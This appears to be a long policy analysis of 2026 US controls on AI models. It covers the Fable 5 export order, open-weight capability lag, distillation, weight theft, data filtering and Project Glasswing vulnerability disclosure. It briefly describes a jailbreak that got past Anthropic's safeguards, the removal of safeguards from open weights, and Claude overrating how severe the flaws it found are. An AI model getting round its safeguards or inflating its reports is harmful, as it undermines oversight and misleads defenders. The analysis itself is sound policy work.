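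Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish its evidence. But the way the dispute ended supports Anthropic's version. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own AI testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, it is hard to see why the government needed to cut off the whole world.

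Anthropic also objected that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The comparison with existing tools would have mattered most in June, because a jailbreak adds little danger if it gives people only what other models already offer.

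### Doubts about the law

The order rested on the Commerce Department's power to place temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and its power to require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, finds the use of both powers novel.

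Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Commerce did not name that item in the letter. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a customer use software remotely was not an export. The same advice complicates the November rule on rented chips. The provision about military intelligence is tied to particular countries, but the letter applied to all foreigners. Mayer Brown does accept that the public record gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

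Ten days earlier, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) had said that its section on frontier models did not authorise compulsory licensing for new models. The letter relied on other laws, so it did not strictly contradict the order, but a company reading the order could not have predicted the letter.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government had similarly avoided a final ruling on encryption by relaxing its rules while Bernstein's case was pending. The main legal question remains open in both cases, so a future administration could try such controls again.

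### The limits on GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

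OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got access on 26 June. The company had expected to stagger the release, but not to need approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI argued that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. Its announcement said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest route to a general release.

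Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) report in *The Next Mythos Moments* that officials lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June. They worry about the precedent because the government acted on whatever happened to come to its attention, so a company that finds something alarming in its own model may now hesitate to tell anyone. They also think Mythos was an easy case compared with biological threats, because defences against those take longer to build.

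### Voluntary reviews since July

In return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Noqta, a Tunisian technology site, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the controls could return if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

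Since then the government has relied on voluntary reviews. Under the June executive order, the director of the NSA decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government such a model up to 30 days before other partners receive it, and the two can choose the early users together. Officials finished the detailed framework in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but it was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

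How voluntary the reviews are is debatable, because a developer that has seen the government switch off a competitor has a good reason to cooperate. OpenAI submitted its Astra model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the optional process, "But we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*.

The White House has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials have tested them. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, citing Politico, says Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The request makes some sense if the purpose is to repair American systems first, but it also delays one of the world's best-funded groups of safety testers.

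On 29 September six companies signed a two-page accord with President Trump, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It says developers of frontier models should monitor them for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee it all. The accord adds no legal requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break such public promises. But Cato complains that the document doesn't make clear when the government may intervene and with what powers, which was the main problem in June.

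Although the November rule ended the control on model weights, access to the strongest models is still limited. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), Mythos 5.2 became available to American public-sector security teams on 1 December through a government cloud service. The teams must first pass Anthropic's own checks. Anthropic now controls much of the access that the June order crudely restricted.

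### China's discussions

The Chinese government has considered a similar measure. In July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), officials met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models and toughening penalties for stealing AI technology. American models such as Mythos had made officials more concerned about protecting China's own.

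If the talks led to any restriction, it did not stop the next major release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, eight days after the report, and later published its weights. A Chinese ban on publishing the best weights would limit their spread more than anything Washington can do to a Chinese developer. But Chinese companies would also lose one of their main attractions for foreign customers, who like being able to run a model on their own computers.

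### How long an off switch works

The encryption controls failed against determined users because the knowledge was already public. Textbooks explained the methods, a few hundred lines of code could implement them, and an ordinary computer could run that code. Fable 5's customers, by contrast, could send questions to the model but could not copy it. When Anthropic switched it off, they kept only its past answers. A competitor that had trained its own model on those answers, a technique called distillation, would have kept whatever that model had learned.

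This gives a government much more power over a hosted model than it ever had over PGP, but only until somebody outside its reach offers an equivalent. Suppose that happens L months after a capability first appears, and the government restricts the original after s months. The restriction can keep the capability scarce for at most

$$L - s$$

months. Mythos Preview appeared about two months before the June order. US government testers put leading Chinese open-weight models six to eight months behind the frontier in mid-2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, which would leave four to six months. Even that may be generous for hacking, since a Chinese model had matched a top American one on important cybersecurity tests by the time the controls ended, as Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* reports.

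American competitors can catch up sooner. Two weeks after the June order, the government had to restrict GPT-5.6 as well, because otherwise the limits on Mythos would have achieved much less. Kapoor and Narayanan had warned about this kind of escalation. The government could contact OpenAI directly, but it has no comparable way to restrict a Chinese model after publication. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that even an American open-weight model might never pass a safety review, because users can remove its safeguards.

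Cutting off foreign access to American AI can also make later orders less effective. At a G7 summit in June, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that both foreign economies and American AI companies would suffer if the United States could cut off access "from one day to the next". In the 1990s, foreign customers could buy encryption from other countries. Foreign customers today can choose a Chinese model that nobody can withdraw, and as more of them do, the next American order will affect fewer people.

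Kapoor and Narayanan use encryption, which later made online banking and shopping possible, as a warning against restricting useful technology. The warning is fair about the harm controls can do, but encryption is weaker evidence about what happens when controls fail. Encryption mostly protects people, while a model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. A four-month delay in the spread of such a model could therefore be worthwhile if defenders use the time to fix flaws, even though a similar delay for encryption would mostly have left people less safe.

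The abandoned January 2025 control on model weights included a sensible way to recognise when it was no longer delaying foreign access. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, it exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the most powerful open-weight model. If a developer had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with less compute would have become exempt. Compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do, but the rule would have let officials stop restricting American models once foreigners could download something comparable.

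## How quickly open-weight models catch up, and what their makers can still shape

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. This lag affects how long a government can keep a capability scarce by restricting closed models. Estimates from 2026 range from about two months to ten. Some of that variation reflects real differences between skills, but much of it comes from different ways of measuring the lag.

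### Measuring the lag

The basic way to measure the lag is to choose a score and count the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150 on it. The first open-weight model to pass that score seems to have been Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6 and came out on 20 April 2026, 256 days (8.4 months) after GPT-5.

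The lag is much shorter when measured at a slightly higher score. Closed models stayed close to 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5. The lag at Kimi's own score of 151.6 is therefore only about five months.

Epoch AI's published average lag is shorter still, at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test favors open-weight models. Requiring a higher score outright would have raised the average to six months.

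*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures only hacking ability. It uses 70 short tasks, ranging from what a technically minded novice could do to expert work, and a set of simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from February 2026. In the 32-step attack, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025.

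The non-profit METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long those tasks take humans. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fitted curves to METR's data. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla found that closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours and that open-weight models would reach that level about four months later.

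Two other estimates use an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked 324 open-weight models up to June 2026 and identified the 23 that beat every earlier one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) made a similar comparison in December.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
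| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking tests | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months for the best model, with a record low of 2.2 and a high of 9.8 |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |
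| Nine public benchmarks, first half of 2026 | First model past each score | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks, first half of 2026 | First model past each score | 8–10 months |

Raschka appears to count back from the day of the comparison, not from each model's release. Ergo came out on 1 December, but the 177 days run from 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, to 3 December. Counted this way, a model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model replaces it.

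### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and how far it lags behind closed models depends heavily on the test. On the Artificial Analysis index, it matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was 66 days older. On AISI's short hacking tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the 32-step attack on a simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. The last result is outside AISI's headline range of four to seven months, though AISI treats its simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

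Long attacks may be harder for open-weight models because the model has to follow a plan over many steps. AISI couldn't tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of the plan. Its test networks also had no active defenders, so the tests don't measure how well open-weight or closed models would do against a well-defended company.

The gap between public and private benchmarks probably has more to do with preparation. Anyone can train a model on questions resembling a public test, and developers of open-weight models seem to do this more aggressively. Artificial Analysis (2026) added private test sets to its index in September to prevent gaming. In July, Kimi K3 was three points behind Fable 5, but after another revision of the index in September it was nine points behind Fable 5.1. Some of the difference comes from the newer Claude model,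 and the two versions of the index aren't really comparable. Private tests can also exaggerate the lag, because researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies, some of which run them badly.

All of these methods leave out closed models that developers hold back for safety or commercial reasons, such as Mythos Preview. Open-weight models therefore lag further behind the best model in existence than behind the best one for sale.

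Estimates also differ on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed, while Epoch AI's estimate of four months is slightly longer than the three months it found for January 2023 to October 2025. According to Mozilla figures reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024, were almost level with open models in February 2025, and led by 3.3 points in mid-2026.

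Mozilla's curves also show the danger of extrapolating. By its calculation, the length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would draw level after

$$\frac{4.4/5.5}{1/3.9 - 1/5.5} \approx 11$$

months. The top of the fraction is the present gap, measured in doublings, and the bottom is how much of it open-weight models close each month. Hardly anyone should plan on this. A new closed model can undo months of catching up in a day, and the newsletter Interconnects describes open-weight models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed ones keep making new tasks possible. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

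For misuse, the average lag matters less than the time open-weight models take to reach a particular dangerous level. Analysts at the research firm RedMonk made this kind of estimate for ordinary work. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, they thought closed models became really useful in November 2025 and open-weight models reached the same level in April 2026, or July at the latest, a lag of five to eight months. AISI's tests are the closest equivalent for hacking, but their results are a reason not to assume that open-weight models will match the large jump of Mythos Preview on the same schedule.

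### Who can run a downloaded model

Few of the people who can download Kimi K3 can run it. The weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's listed set-up needs 64 or more AI chips. In September 2026 the best open-weight model that fitted on one server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fitted on one chip scored 23 points below. The best open-weight model of any size was only two or three points behind the leading closed ones. Choosing a model small enough for affordable hardware therefore lowers performance much more than choosing an open-weight model does.

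This keeps the strongest models away from most individuals, but not from a company or a well-funded criminal group, because both can rent chips. At $3 per chip per hour, 64 chips would cost about $9,200 for a weekend.

Most people use large open-weight models through hosting companies, and competition among them keeps prices low. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported in July that DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (small chunks of text) for a model that another company offered for $0.18. In AISI's simulated attacks, a run that cost about $85 with a Claude model cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a host knows who is paying, can watch for suspicious use and can close an account. So a government keeps some of the control it has over closed models until the same capability can run on hardware that people own.

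Mozilla estimates that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4's fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, or by a factor of about 3.7 a year. A capability that needs 64 chips today may need only a few within two or three years. Publishing a model's weights therefore starts a second lag, between when large organisations can run it privately and when almost anyone can.

### Published methods and staff who move

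The ability to build frontier models spreads between developers in four ways: through published methods, staff who change jobs, distillation and theft. Governments can do the most about theft and something about distillation, but they have much less control over published methods and staff moves.

A method can spread even when its inventor keeps it secret, because a working model shows competitors what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which solved hard problems by reasoning at length before it answered, but kept most of the training method secret. DeepSeek's R1 matched several of o1-preview's scores 130 days later. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on how it had trained the model, so others no longer had to rediscover the method.

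The US government could discourage American companies from publishing their research, though most already publish much less than they used to. Requiring secrecy would raise the same free-speech problem that arose over encryption code, and it wouldn't stop Chinese developers from publishing their discoveries. It would also slow American academics, who depend on published work.

Staff who change employers take knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which promising ideas failed. In December 2025, for example, Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. California, where most American frontier developers are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Governments can prosecute people who take documents with them, but they can't make people forget what they know. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former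 Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of companies in China. Stricter visa rules might backfire by sending researchers home to work for a rival.

### Distillation

A stronger model's answers are useful for distillation because they show a skill step by step, and the developer collecting them doesn't have to pay experts to write them. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service but isn't in itself illegal. Developers whose models are distilled complain of broken contracts rather than copyright infringement, partly because the law on who owns a model's weights and outputs is unsettled.

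In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. One allegation was that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Mozilla's report called this allegation "asserted, and unshown".

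The dates suggest that Fable 5 can't have been the main source of Kimi K3's ability. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, about five weeks after Fable 5 first appeared, and the June export order had kept Fable 5 offline for half that time. Five weeks could be enough for a late stage of training that improves particular skills, but it is far too short to train a model from start to finish. Moonshot could also have been using older Claude models for much longer.

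Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had replied in talks in July that distillation was a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more likely, because DeepSeek and others have published many technical advances of their own, and a developer needs a strong model before it can learn much from a better one's answers. Distillation could still explain a good part of how quickly the followers catch up, and it fits the pattern of models getting close to the frontier without passing it.

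A government can make distillation harder by requiring companies to check who their customers are, or by sanctioning firms that use fake accounts. Developers can limit suspicious accounts and hide a model's full reasoning, as OpenAI has done since o1. But a distiller's questions look much like any other customer's, and the answers can pass through resellers or appear on public websites. Measures strict enough to stop distillation completely would probably also stop a lot of legitimate use.

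### Theft

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets its capabilities immediately. Governments and developers have the most to gain from preventing such theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, described 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribing employees to breaking into servers.

The large size of frontier models helps defenders because it makes the weights slower to steal. Copying a file the size of Kimi K3's weights out of a building takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. If the servers that hold the weights can send out only ten megabits per second, the transfer takes more than two weeks, and someone may notice it. Anthropic introduced a limit of this kind in 2025. But even if every closed developer secured its weights, other companies could still publish theirs.

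### When and on what terms to publish

The developer of an open-weight model makes its most important decisions before publication. It can publish the weights at once, wait, publish only a smaller version or publish nothing. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and released the weights 12 days later. Meta released Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days with Llama 3.1. It never released the weights of a later model, Behemoth, and its newer Muse Spark is closed. RedMonk found that the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights has generally lengthened, and that the reasons for it have shifted from safety reviews to commercial considerations.

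Business plans now explain most release policies. Alibaba and Google use open-weight models to attract customers to their cloud services, and Nvidia uses them to sell chips. Amazon, the largest cloud provider, released Ergo for businesses that don't want to send their data to a model vendor. PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* reports that Ergo costs a tenth as much as the closed models that outperform it. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer founded and backs DeepSeek, but Moonshot has no other large business to support it. Mozilla estimates that open models handle about a third of AI use but earn only 4% of the revenue, so developers have a strong reason to close their best models once they can charge for them. China's government reduces that pressure with an $8 billion fund that supports companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

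Some developers try to keep part of the revenue through licences. Moonshot's terms for K3 are stricter than those for K2. Alibaba lets anyone use a small model in its Qwen 3.8 family for any purpose, but restricts commercial use of the largest. These terms influence companies that worry about lawsuits, but criminals will ignore them.

If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the most useful first step is to find out how dangerous malicious users could make it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The copy still did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model, so the company concluded that publication would add little danger. The test was sensible, but it depends on the developer trying as hard as a determined attacker would, and the developer can't withdraw the model if someone later finds a better technique.

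### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove safeguards that the developer added after the main training, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests. Developers have therefore tried leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start.

The best evidence for this approach comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material relevant to biological weapons filtered out. The filtered models did much worse on questions about that material and no worse on other subjects. Their scores on that material stayed low even after further training on about 300 million tokens of text on dangerous biology. Safeguards added after a model's initial training had been much less resistant to such further training. But the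 models in the study were a tiny fraction of the size of Kimi K3. They could also still use dangerous information included in a prompt, so filtering helps less if a model can search the internet.

Moonshot tried something similar to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026. That is still far above the previous model's 33%, and the filter removed only about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made.

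Hacking skill is probably harder to filter out of a model than dangerous knowledge of biology, because it depends heavily on general programming ability. A model that can find and fix errors in a program already has most of what it needs to find one that an attacker could use. Growing a dangerous virus depends more on specific facts and laboratory tricks, which a developer can remove without making the model much less useful.

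Outsiders can't easily check what a developer has filtered. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of its training data. A buyer or a government has to rely on tests of the finished model, and a low score on dangerous tasks might mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough. Filtering also works only if every leading open-weight developer does it, because people who want help with an attack will use a model from one that doesn't.

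### The dispute over banning Chinese models

Kimi K3 came so close to the frontier in July 2026 that it caused a political dispute. Less than a week after its release, the White House accused Chinese companies of improper distillation and suggested it might sanction them or ban American firms from using their models. Some officials reportedly wanted to add the developers to trade blacklists, while others preferred to warn companies against using Chinese models.

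Opponents of restrictions on open models organised quickly. Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted a letter against them, with signatories including Microsoft, IBM, Dell and the French developer Mistral. According to IDC (2026), the letter called for policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to distinguish legitimate distillation from misappropriation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign at first, but Google and OpenAI did the next day. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed.

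Supporters of restrictions worried mainly about misuse and dependence on China. Anthropic has long argued that open-weight models lack adequate protection against use in cyber and biological attacks, and AISI agrees that publishing the weights of a dangerous model creates a permanent risk. Chinese models' share of the tokens that businesses used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. Their share in the whole economy is surely much lower, because OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models, but officials still worried about losing the American lead and about new openings for hackers.

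The other side answered that biological and nuclear weapons need far more than software, although that argument is harder to make about malware. Open-weight models also help defenders. When hackers attacked Hugging Face, which hosts most of the world's open-weight models, the company tried to use closed frontier models to respond, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used one of Z.ai's GLM models instead. Cost matters too. In Artificial Analysis's July tests, an average task cost $2.75 with Fable, $0.95 with Kimi K3 and $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model.

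Most of the participants had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft rents out chips, and Anthropic sells access to a closed model that K3 undercuts. OpenAI's signature is somewhat more persuasive because the company also loses customers to cheap Chinese models, though it has published open-weight models of its own.

A ban on American use of Chinese models would do very little to prevent misuse, because the weights are on computers worldwide and a criminal planning to hack a hospital would ignore the ban. The case for a ban is stronger if the aim is to keep the models out of sensitive American systems, where a hidden flaw could do harm, but a rule covering only those systems would achieve the same thing. Sanctions for distillation make more sense than a general ban because they punish conduct that a company can stop. However, they would require the government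 to publish better evidence than it had published by September, and they would have limited force against companies that earn little abroad and have state support.

Hindustan Times reported that the government's unpredictable decisions about access to models such as Fable were also pushing customers towards Chinese models. American open-weight models are as hard to switch off as Chinese ones, and as they improve, a ban on Chinese models would harm American companies less. By Raschka's count, a company that switched from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Ergo in December 2026 would have lost 84 days of model progress.

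## Preparing defences before a capability spreads

A few months' delay before a capability spreads is useful only if people use it to prepare. Software security in 2026 was the first large test of whether they would. In April, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. The defenders have found flaws much faster than anyone can fix them.

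### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model leads to a disaster. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it, the use does some initial harm, and that harm causes wider damage. Export controls and safeguards inside models affect development and spread. Adaptation is meant to reduce the harm capabilities do without changing which ones exist or who has them. Climate policy makes a similar distinction between cutting emissions and building flood defences.

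Adaptation can avoid a harmful use, defend against the initial harm or remedy the damage. Most of the software examples below come from the paper, and the biological ones follow the same scheme.

| Aim | Cyberattack on a power grid | Release of a dangerous virus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the harmful use | Agreements to prosecute hackers across borders, better detection of intruders | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
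| Defend against the initial harm | Repaired software, shared warnings | Vaccines, masks, filtered air |
| Remedy the damage | Backup systems, rapid repair plans, compensation | Treatments, plans to keep hospitals running |

Repairing a software flaw is an unusually good defence because it works against every attacker, whichever model they use. AI has mostly sped up finding flaws, but somebody still has to check that each flaw is real, tell the people who maintain the software, write a patch, release it and get users to install it.

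Anthropic's effort also wasn't pure adaptation. Defenders got a head start only because Anthropic kept the model from everyone else, which is containment.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It opened an AI model to partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use the model to search for flaws in their own programs and in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

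On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Ten days later the US export order, an attempt at containment, hindered defenders by cutting partners off from the newer Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

The length of the head start depends on which rival counts as having ended it. OpenAI had a model with similar abilities by late June, though it limited access too. In August, about four months after Glasswing began, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. In Z.ai's own tests of how well models develop attacks, it trailed only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then gave security partners two weeks to test the model before it released the weights.

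Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, so it may not have fully matched Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many others would have comparable models within six to twelve months. That forecast now looks about right, or slightly too slow.

In October Anthropic moved to three levels of access for vetted security teams. In a test of 50 hacking tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all of them for ordinary users, 46 for teams approved for defensive work and none for teams approved to carry out authorised attacks, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The third level has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group of organisations that test safety-critical systems such as power grids. Glasswing's partners were to move to this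 level. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet the group's members, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

### Companies that repair their own software

The companies that own their software seem to have used the time well. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* (2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and Mozilla's own better methods for filtering out false alarms. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft attributed the volume to language models.

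Anthropic says that its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that the true impact is probably at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey. Outsiders can't check these figures or find out how many of the flaws the partners fixed. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier made a similar complaint about earlier results, saying that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details.

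Public records show a very large increase in reported software flaws. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws published by notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total for all software had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so if that share holds while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too.

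### The dispute over open-source fixes

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its scans have found in open-source software. On 2 November, it listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On those figures, maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

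The security firm VulnCheck called this a "staggering failure". In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity writes that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. He could attribute 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited only two of them.

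Anthropic's own summary (2026) gives a higher number, reporting that maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that this number includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report, while VulnCheck counted only ledger entries with the status "fixed". In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) noted that the summary claimed 421 patches. Anthropic's count therefore rose by 208 while the ledger gained 15, which suggests that the ledger is a poor guide to how fast maintainers are working. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, as KIberblick also notes, and Anthropic sells the model.

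Even 12% is low after seven months. On 22 May the summary had shown 1,596 reports and 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 | +3 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18 |

At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports. But many of the reports don't need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, often because maintainers had asked for all its findings.

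Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's recent reports by early November and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. Anthropic says that 94.2% of findings are real, but that figure covers only the 17% that outside security firms have reviewed, and it includes flaws that somebody else had already reported. Claude also tends to overstate how serious flaws are. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers, according to Garrity.

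VulnCheck takes the small number of exploited flaws as evidence that the danger was overstated. The small number might equally mean that Glasswing worked, since a flaw that defenders find and fix first should go unexploited. The figures are consistent with both explanations, and most of the flaws Anthropic has reported are still secret.

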